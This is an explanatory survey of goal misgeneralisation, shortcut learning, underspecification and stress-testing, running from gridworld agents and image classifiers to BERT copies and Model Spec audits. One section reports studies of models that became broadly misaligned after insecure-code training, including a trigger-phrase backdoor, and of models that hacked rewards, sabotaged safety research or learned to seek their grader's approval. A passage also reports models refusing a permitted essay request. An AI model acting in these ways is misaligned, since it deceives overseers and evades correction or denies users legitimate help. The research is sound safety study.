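In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns continuously in a world that never resets, with no separate test, and the experimenters ran 256 copies of it at once. At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. As it improved, it earned more reward, until it was chopping trees faster than they grew back. Most of the copies then lost all their trees, and reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learned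 to leave the last one to three trees alone. The trees recovered, and in the end it usually kept between six and nine standing.

While the agent was clumsy, it had to improve in the same way whether the goal was "chop sustainably" or "chop as fast as possible", so it could not learn the difference from its experience. More of that experience would not have helped, because only a skilled agent could clear the grid. The experimenters could have started some episodes with two or three trees, but only if they had foreseen the shortage. The agent recovered because it was still learning and because new trees slowly grew on an empty grid. In other runs, where trees could not regrow on an empty grid, the agent still chopped the last tree and then had nothing left to learn from.

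### How rare is too rare?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when corrective examples become too rare to have an effect. Its example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner, so in most mazes going to the corner is as good as going to the cheese. A maze is "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the corner can lose more than some amount *C* of the reward for reaching the cheese. The share of such mazes in training is α, and rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

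The corner-seeking agent loses nothing in ordinary mazes and at most 1 in a distinguishing maze, so its average loss is at most α. Real training never finds the very best policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best average, then it can stop at the corner-seeking one whenever

α ≤ ε

If distinguishing mazes make up a share β of the mazes such an agent meets in use, it can lose more than β*C* on average. With α at 0.5%, ε at 1%, β at 90% and *C* at 0.8, the agent can pass training and then lose more than 72% of the maximum reward. The theorem shows that training permits this outcome, but not how likely it is, which depends on inductive bias.

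One remedy is to raise α by adding more distinguishing mazes, as in CoinRun. This requires knowing in advance which mazes distinguish the two aims, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training objective instead. An agent's regret in a maze is the highest expected reward any agent could get there minus this agent's expected reward. A second program, the adversary, searches for mazes where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. An agent that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available mazes.

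An adversary that only minimized the mouse's reward might choose mazes where the cheese is walled off. The mouse would score zero there whatever it did, so it would learn nothing. Regret subtracts the mouse's reward from the best possible reward, so it is also zero in such a maze, and an adversary that maximized regret would not choose it.

In simulated grids, standard training on randomly chosen levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods did better but did not always prevent it, because real adversaries and agents fall short of the ideal ones in the theorem. The method also needs a generator that can produce mazes with the cheese outside the corner, so that the adversary can choose them, and a reward that is correct in those mazes.

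### Fifty-six waterbirds on land

Image classifiers present the same problem without an agent. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matched the bird. The 4,795 training images were divided like this:

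| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on the worst group, although it had classified every training image correctly, including all 240 with a mismatched background. It had apparently memorised many of those 240 images instead of learning to recognise the bird itself, and memorising them did not help enough with new ones.

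Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to reduce the error of the worst-performing group, rather than the average error that standard training reduces. This alone raised accuracy on the worst group to 76.9%. Changing how much each group counts has little effect on a network that already fits every training image, because almost no error remains in any group. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which made memorising harder, raised accuracy on the worst group to 84.6%, while average accuracy fell only to 96.6%.

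Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler method in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, discarding images until every group was the size of the smallest. A network trained on the remaining 224 images, 56 per group, got about 89% right on the worst group. So 56 examples of the rare combination were enough once thousands of ordinary ones no longer outweighed them. So few were needed probably because the networks had already trained on a large collection of general photographs, since a network starting from nothing could hardly learn what a waterbird looks like from 112 pictures.

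Together with CoinRun, these results show that no single percentage of exceptions is enough in every case. Random coins in 2% of levels made a large difference, but with mismatched backgrounds in 5% of images, a network still misclassified 40% of the group it did worst on. The share needed depends on how easy the shortcut is, how hard the intended rule is, and whether the system can memorise the exceptions. The bird methods also need a label for each image's background, so someone must already suspect that the background matters, which is the difficult part when an edge case is unforeseen.

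### Robots that follow the camera angle

*When Listening Becomes Easier*, from October 2026, reports a more practical version of the same experiment, using robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The experimenters trained several of these models on two simulated tasks, which involved bowls in different places. Each task had its own camera angle, so a model could tell the tasks apart without reading the instruction. The experimenters then swapped the angles. The table gives averages over three training runs, and the last column is what remains after subtracting the two before it.

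| Model | Success with usual angle | Success with swapped angle | Went for the wrong bowl | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

π0 and SmolVLA both failed at least nine times in ten after the swap, but in different ways. π0 went for the bowl that matched the camera angle. SmolVLA never did, but it seldom finished the task it had been told to do, which looks more like a capability failure.

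All the models had the same training data, so the data alone did not determine which rule they learned. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older version of the pretrained model that interprets images and text. A variant built on the pretrained model with the best average benchmark scores had a low success rate and often followed the camera angle, so greater general ability did not protect against the shortcut.

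The experimenters also tried a remedy that needs no new data. During training, a small extra network is trained to predict the task from the image features, while the main model is trained to change those features so that the prediction becomes harder. Because the features keep changing, the written instruction becomes a more reliable signal of the task. With this training, π0 went for the wrong bowl 0% of the time, down from 99%, and its success with swapped camera angles rose from 0% to 48%. SmolVLA's success rose from 10% to 73%. The remedy worked less well on a newer model, π0.5, which still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time in one of three runs and became worse at the original tasks.

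A physical robot behaved similarly. It was instructed to put a cup on the left or the right, and in training each cup colour always went with the same side. With the colours swapped, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour instead of the instruction in 17.5% of trials. When the training scenes for one side also had a blue towel in the background, it followed the visual cues in every trial. After training with the remedy, it followed the instruction every time. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might have gone differently.

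A more serious weakness of the remedy is that the experimenters chose its strength for each model by checking which setting did best on swapped scenes, which they could do because they knew which cue to swap. A team worried about an unknown cue would have only ordinary scenes, and the experimenters acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to set the strength using those alone.

In all these experiments, the experimenters chose the cue or the gap, so they knew what to test. They changed one thing and held the rest fixed, which makes the results good evidence about causes. But like the arithmetic experiment with planted signals, these experiments can't show how often real training data contain a cue that is so easy to exploit. The effect sizes are also specific to their settings, so there is no reason to expect that changing 2% of a chatbot's training data would fix its failures.

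### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can learn to rely on a pattern that holds only in their training data. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models that earned reward for answering multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose by position, and they did so even on types of question they had never trained on. The training data contained nothing false. Further training with the correct answer in varied positions reversed the change, but unevenly.

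*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reports a result that was much harder to predict from the training data than the habit learned in that experiment. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to requests for code with code that has security holes, without mentioning them. On a small set of selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did.

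"Emergent Misalignment" also changed the training data to test why training a model on insecure code made it broadly misaligned. In one version, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not the cause. The effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it. The original examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms people".

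In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so ordinary test questions would not have revealed the problem. More varied data also led the model to generalize the wrong behavior more widely. For the same number of training steps, 6,000 distinct examples produced more misalignment than 500 did.

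The effect also occurs with training data other than insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces it partly to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to toxic characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour on the paper's tests.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used real training environments from the AI company Anthropic. They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, although training had rewarded neither. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. More varied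 safety training worked better, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. A model told this still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour, much as with the security class.

These experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in situations very different from those it was trained on, but they do not measure how often ordinary training does so. The trainers of the insecure-code model deliberately gave it bad examples, and the 20% comes from questions chosen to bring out the effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model about the cheats beforehand.

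### Is broader training data the answer?

If bad behaviour can spread from narrow training, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. They designed each conversation to call for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or caution about irreversible steps. They trained one model on a mixture of 5% these conversations and 95% standard data, and a second on standard data alone, with the same amount of computing.

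The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Statistically significant changes included 30 improvements and three declines. In a stricter test, the extra 5% was only health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including some for deception and for cheating at coding. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

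This is the best evidence that a modest amount of well-chosen data can improve behaviour well beyond the situations it covers. But each evaluation gives an average, and a higher average doesn't rule out a serious failure on a rare input. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated across models, at about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement, so good results on their 53 evaluations are limited evidence of how a model would do on a new one.

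More varied training may also do harm. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader rewards and produces that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if training was varied enough. Each tenfold cut in its starting probability required multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

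In an invented example, much cruder than either model, trainers divide 1,000 steps equally among several kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick that earns reward, and at the start each trick is 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. Whenever a strategy earns reward in a step, its weight grows by 1%. A trick grows only during steps on its own kind of task, while reasoning about the grader grows during every step.

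| Kinds of task | Growth of each trick | Growth of reasoning about the grader | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold | Trick, 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 145-fold | 21,000-fold | Trick, 7 to 1 |
| 4 | 12-fold | 21,000-fold | Reasoning about the grader, 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 21,000-fold | Reasoning about the grader, 8 to 1 |

Evidence that real models become reward-seekers is mixed. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in July 2026 on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favored. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and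 after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including their training, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

The prediction and OpenAI's results are compatible. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed what 5% of the training rewarded, while the prediction concerns spreading the same amount of computing over more kinds of environment. Variety favours general strategies over narrow tricks, whether those strategies are good or bad. Doing what the user asked for is as general as pleasing the grader, so in the invented example it would grow just as fast. Variety therefore doesn't determine which general strategy prevails.

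Reward-seeking is harder to train away than a habit of running to the right. Placing a coin in the middle of a level gives more reward to an agent that seeks coins than to one that runs past, but no level similarly disadvantages an agent that seeks reward itself. If the grader is accurate, an agent that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores just as well as one that tries to help. If the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeker can exploit them and score higher. The helpful agent scores higher only where the reward-seeker predicts the grader wrongly, or spends so much effort on predicting that its work suffers. Adding more environments with the same kind of grader does not change this, and a more capable model will probably make fewer wrong predictions.

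## Comparisons of models that pass the same tests

The experimenters who moved the coin and swapped the camera angles knew which cue to change. A team that doesn't know can train several models to meet the same requirement and look for inputs on which they give different answers. If all the models pass the held-out test but their answers to some input differ, passing the test doesn't determine the answer to that input, which is the underspecification defined earlier.

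This comparison can reveal errors even when nobody has labelled the inputs. Suppose each question has one right answer, and two models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂. Wherever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the share *d* of questions on which they disagree satisfies

*d* ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂

Two models that each score 99% on ordinary inputs can disagree on at most 2% of them, because at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree. If the same two models disagree on 30% of some rare type of input, their average error rate on that type is at least 15%. Agreement doesn't show that the models are right, because both can give the same wrong answer every time.

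### Fifty seeds

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour and colleagues, describes an experiment with 50 copies of a standard image classifier trained on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test they scored 75.9%, plus or minus 0.11 percentage points. On photographs that the experimenters had deliberately corrupted, for instance by pixelation or motion blur, the scores varied about ten times as much for some kinds of corruption. This variation was still only about one percentage point, and no seed made a good classifier useless. But the ordinary test scores gave almost no guidance about which copies would handle blur best.

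### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three kinds. The last column of the table adds a weakness of each.

| Stress test | What testers do | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Split an ordinary test set into groups and score each one | Compare patients with different skin types | Groups that nobody has labelled |
| Shifted | Score the model on new inputs that differ in a chosen way | Use photographs from a new camera | Rare failures within the new inputs |
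| Contrastive | Change one thing in an input and compare the two answers | Swap "he" for "she" in a sentence | Errors that the change doesn't affect |

The radiologist who sorted hip fractures by type ran a stratified test, and moving the stars and moons was a shifted test. A contrastive test often needs no correct labels, because if a change that shouldn't matter alters the model's answer, the model depends on something it should ignore.

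Two of the experiments used medical models. In one, models looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the experimenters tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. D'Amour and Heller report that results on the new camera varied more between seeds than one would expect from the ordinary test scores. In the other, models identified skin conditions, and the experimenters scored them separately for each estimated skin type. Accuracy within these groups varied with the seed, while overall accuracy stayed stable. This result is weaker because scores for small groups vary by chance, and the variation looked systematic only for skin type IV.

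Genetic risk scores are much simpler models, and they give a clearer result. A score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so within one population several of them can serve equally well as markers for the same underlying cause. Different variants are inherited together in different populations, so a marker that works in one may be useless in another. D'Amour and colleagues compared 1,000 scores that predicted about equally well in the population used to build them. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in that population and in another was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Choosing the most accurate score in the first population was therefore almost no help in finding a good one for the second.

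In each of these cases, the experimenters knew which property to test because they knew something about how the models would be used. For example, they knew that clinics buy new cameras and that patients have different skin. Models trained from different random seeds can differ in a property, but nobody will see the difference unless they think to measure that property.

### One hundred copies of BERT

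The largest differences between near-identical models appear in language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained language model, BERT, to judge whether the first of two sentences implies the second. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

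All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. Two models with 84% accuracy could disagree on as many as 32% of the questions, but pairs of these models disagreed on only 6.9%, so they behaved very similarly on this test.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to make a shortcut fail. In ordinary data, when the second sentence uses only words from the first, the first usually implies it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where guessing would score 50%, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

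| Type of sentence pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive turned into active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The models also seem to fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models. Training error can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and the valleys contain settings with low error. The models that used grammar lay in a different valley from those that matched words. Small changes during training probably determined which valley a model ended up in.

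McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would make the models vary even more. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supports this. On the pairs that defeat the shortcut, models agreed 88% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 82% if they didn't. Accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. On most ordinary tests, using different pretraining seeds added only 1 or 2 points of disagreement.

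Researchers who train only a few models can easily miss such a split. If one training run in ten produces a model that behaves differently, five runs have a 41% chance of including both kinds of model, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. The rarer kind may also be the one that people want. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Liška and colleagues in which most of 5,000 small networks failed to combine familiar operations in new ways, but a small number succeeded.

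BERT is very small by today's standards, and a company that spends heavily on pretraining a model won't do it 100 times to see what varies. We can't infer much from the figures for particular sentences about current models, which easily handle sentences about doctors and lawyers. The BERT models varied because the ordinary test contained too few cases on which the two rules differ, and that explanation still applies to current models.

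### When accuracy carries over

In many comparisons, models that score better on familiar data also do better on other data quite reliably. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. With both axes rescaled in a standard way, the points often fell very close to a straight line. The table gives *R*², which is 1 for a perfect line.

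| Familiar data | Shifted data | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten classes | New photographs, same classes | 0.997 |
| The same ten classes | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Animals at some camera traps | Other camera traps, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Animals at some camera traps | Other camera traps, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
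| The same ten classes | Random noise added to each pixel | 0.44 |

The line usually lay below the line of equal accuracy, so the models were less accurate on shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Training on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes changed the line.

A simple theory from Miller and colleagues explains why a line might appear. Suppose two classes form two round clouds of points, and a model draws a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy depends on one number, *m*, the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's spread:

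accuracy = Φ(*m*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a shift moves the clouds' centres closer together by a factor α and widens their spread by a factor γ, every model's *m* is multiplied by α/γ, so the models keep their order. When α/γ is 0.7, accuracy drops from 84.1% to 75.8% for a model with *m* = 1, and from 97.7% to 91.9% for a model with *m* = 2.

The shift in the theory may also push the clouds in a random direction. This has little effect when the data have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost at right angles to whatever a given model relies on. But the line can disappear if someone chooses the direction with knowledge of the models. The weak directions of random-feature models, described earlier, were chosen this way, so the two theorems don't conflict.

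Noise breaks the linear relation between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on the changed inputs for a related reason. Suppose two models each rely on one feature. The first feature averages +10 in one class and −10 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10. The second averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Both models are right 84.1% of the time. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 is added to both features, the first model is still right 83.7% of the time, but the second falls to 67.3%. If the noise were proportional to each feature's standard deviation, both models' accuracy would fall equally. When Miller and colleagues gave noise the same pattern of variation as the real photographs they tested, the *R*² of the linear fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

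A model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on new data when a shift makes the task harder for every model in the same proportion, but not when the shift damages one cue and spares another. In an example of the second case, models trained to find tumours in breast tissue slides from some hospitals were tested on slides from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

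Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when training labels contain errors and the data contain many irrelevant features. Shortcuts can also cause it. The invented model that used chest drains scored higher than its rival, 94% to 90%, but it would do worse on patients who had no drain.

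These results are also consistent with those of McCoy and colleagues, who held model quality fixed, because Miller and colleagues compared models of widely varying quality. An *R*² of 0.99 means that the standard deviation around the line is about a tenth of the total standard deviation. If accuracy on the shifted test has a standard deviation of 15 points across all the models, models with the same accuracy on the familiar test could still differ by a point or two on the shifted one, about what D'Amour and colleagues saw with blur.

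The test sets also differ. Most of the shifted sets that gave good lines were broad collections of photographs, in which any rare type of input would have little effect on the average, while the swapped sentences test one rare type alone. The line is good evidence that the more accurate model will hold up better in general use. It is weak evidence about how the model will handle a particular rare input, and almost no evidence if a shortcut fails on that input.

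### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Passive sentences were among the hardest for the 100 copies of BERT. Nearly all the copies labeled "The senators helped the managers" as following from "The senators were helped by the managers". Mean accuracy was 1%, so two copies agreed, on average, on at least 98% of these questions. A team that looked only for disagreement between copies with different random seeds would have missed this error.

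The ordinary test shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. All 100 models got 526 of its 9,815 questions wrong. If each model had erred independently on 16% of questions, almost certainly no question would have been missed by all 100. The failures clustered on hard inputs, as they did with Littlewood and Strigini's pairs of programs. Models trained on the same data with the same architecture also share any shortcuts that the data and architecture lead to. In a few of the 526 cases, though, McCoy and colleagues thought the label was arguably wrong, so the models may have been right.

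Some researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from agreement between models. Baek and colleagues found that when models' accuracies on familiar and new inputs, plotted against each other, fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree fall on the same line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies this to large pretrained models. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can find the line using unlabelled inputs from a new setting, then use it to estimate a model's accuracy there from its accuracy on familiar inputs. If pairs that agree on 90% of familiar inputs agree on 80% of new ones, a model that is 90% accurate on familiar inputs should be about 80% accurate on new ones.

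Estimating accuracy from agreement between models fails when the data contain a misleading cue, which is the case that matters most for shortcuts. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly without such a cue, but that agreement was higher than accuracy with one, because models that rely on the same cue make the same mistakes. An accuracy estimate based on agreement would then be too high. The points also bent into a curve, so an engineer who plotted them would at least see a sign of the problem.

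Agreement between networks with different architectures and pretraining is stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between 100 networks that differ only in their random seed, because the more varied networks are less likely to share a mistake. The largest language models differ in architecture and pretraining, but they have all learned from much of the same internet text, so they may still share mistakes.

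### Stress-testing written rules

Companies that make chatbots now write down how they want them to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. When several models are meant to follow the same document, researchers can look for cases where it doesn't specify the answer.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. They also wrote versions in which the user leans towards one value. After filtering, the main set had over 300,000 requests.

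Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the scenario's two values. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 2 and six score 5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed wide divergence across most of the models.

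That is nearly a quarter of the set, but it doesn't show how often chatbots disagree in normal use, since every scenario was built to force a choice. The way the choice is forced also matters. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 language models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" to the abstract questions. For many of the models, the correlation fell to zero or below when they could also answer "depends" to the dilemmas. The models in Zhang and colleagues' test wrote free replies and could hedge, but many of the requests included instructions not to.

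To relate disagreement among the models to the rules, Zhang and colleagues gave three of the twelve models the Model Spec and had them judge whether answers by the five OpenAI models complied with it. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models being judged. The table shows the majority verdicts on two samples of 1,000 scenarios. An answer counts as flagged if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

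| Verdict on the five answers | Random scenarios | Scenarios that divided OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass, some flagged | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues sorted scenarios more finely by disagreement, the judges flagged all five models in 9.7% of the most divisive cases and 0.7% of the least divisive. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may permit no answer. In some cases they found that the rules did conflict. One principle required the model to assume that users mean well, another required it to avoid helping with harm, and the two conflicted when a request had both innocent and dangerous uses.

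Five models can also fail together for other reasons. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec usually describes behaviour intended for up to three months later, so a shared violation may only mean that training hadn't caught up. The most common result in the divisive sample was a mixture of passes and flags. In those cases the judges thought that the text favoured some answers over others, so the fault is more likely in training, and rewriting the rule wouldn't fix it.

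The judges themselves were not very reliable. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. On average two judges agreed 72% of the time, but judges who flagged answers at random at those rates would have agreed 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

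On the scale for agreement between judges, 0 would mean chance and 1 would mean perfect agreement. The rule for combining the judges' verdicts greatly affects the results. If one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, the share of the most divisive scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disputes to different readings of the text. In one case, a model declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. One judge thought the refusal served the user's real interests, while another thought it broke a rule that lets users transform their own material, and people could easily disagree in the same way.

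In one scenario, the models disagreed little, yet every model was flagged. A user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all five OpenAI models refused. Zhang and colleagues read the refusals as a breach of the Model Spec, under which models were supposed to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The spec also called for factual accuracy, which may be why the models refused. Their agreement doesn't show whether refusing complied with the spec.

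### Have later versions closed the gaps?

Zhang and colleagues used the April 2025 Model Spec, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the five models from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several revisions of the Model Spec. The September 2025 revision added principles for agents and placed the top level of rules above the next, which had previously ranked equally with it. In principle, this settles any conflict between rules on those two levels. Later revisions added guidance on mental health and on users under 18, and the August 2026 revision clarified how a model should handle false premises.

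Some rules of equal rank still conflict. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) audited the August 2026 text without examining how any model behaves under it. They split the text into 405 rules and grouped related rules of the same rank. A language model then searched each group for contradictions. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation in which no answer could satisfy both rules, explain why, and check that nothing else in the text resolved the conflict. The model reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five.

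One of the five concerns false premises, the subject of that month's clarification. A developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires translating without comment when software will read the output, and another requires pointing out false premises. Another conflict involves a user's request for a fictional monologue defending slavery, since one rule requires a clear statement that such abuses are wrong and another forbids imposing a point of view on creative work. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the reports and began discussing them.

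Five contradictions is a small number for a document of this length, but other gaps remain uncounted. The audit covered only outright contradictions and not vague wording, which caused much of the trouble among Zhang and colleagues' judges. Comparing the two results therefore can't measure progress. Only running the old scenarios against the new text would show whether the gaps Zhang and colleagues found have closed. The audit does give reason for some caution about contradictions that language models report. When Xie and colleagues stopped requiring a worked-out case, the same model reported 221 contradictions, of which three were real. Most of the others disappeared once a reader considered an exception or example elsewhere in the document.

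OpenAI also publishes its own compliance tests and reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones. A small part of that improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests try to cover as many statements in the document as possible, with a few examples each. They are a reasonable check on whether a model follows a rule in a typical case, but weak evidence about unusual cases where two rules conflict. OpenAI says that "no training process can cover everything" in the long tail of real use.

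Comparing models can reveal that training failed to instil a clear rule, which an audit of the text can't detect. But the comparison will miss a conflict between rules if every model resolves it in the same way, though reading the text could reveal it. For example, if all the models translate the sentence about Canberra without comment, their answers will match and the comparison won't show that the rules conflict.

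## Deliberate searches for failures

Nearly all of 100 copies of BERT made the same error on passive sentences, so comparing the copies could not expose it. Random testing can take a very long time to expose such an error. Testers who probe a system choose inputs that seem likely to make it fail, however common or rare those inputs are in use.

### How an automated search works

A person can probe a system by thinking of awkward cases and trying them. An automated search does this in a loop. It proposes a batch of candidate inputs, scores each one with a quick estimate of how likely the system is to fail on it, and runs the system on the highest-scoring ones. It uses the results to choose the next batch, and stops when the system fails or the search reaches its limit on time or computation.

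The hard part of searching for rare failures is scoring the runs. If each run is scored only as "failed" or "did not fail", almost every run gets the same score, and the scores don't show where to search next. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem for two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell. A typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 test episodes, about as many as it had trained on, would include only about three falls.

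Early in training, however, the agents failed often, and Uesato and colleagues trained a network on records of those runs to predict how likely an agent was to fail from a given start. To test a finished agent, they drew many starts from the usual distribution, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. Predicting the risk of a start takes far less computation than running the agent from it. If one start in 1,000 is dangerous and the predictor always ranks dangerous starts first, each run has a 63% chance of using a dangerous start, because that is the chance that a batch of 1,000 contains at least one. The chance would be 0.1% if the start were picked at random.

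The table gives the median over five agents of each kind.

| | Random testing | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving, time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
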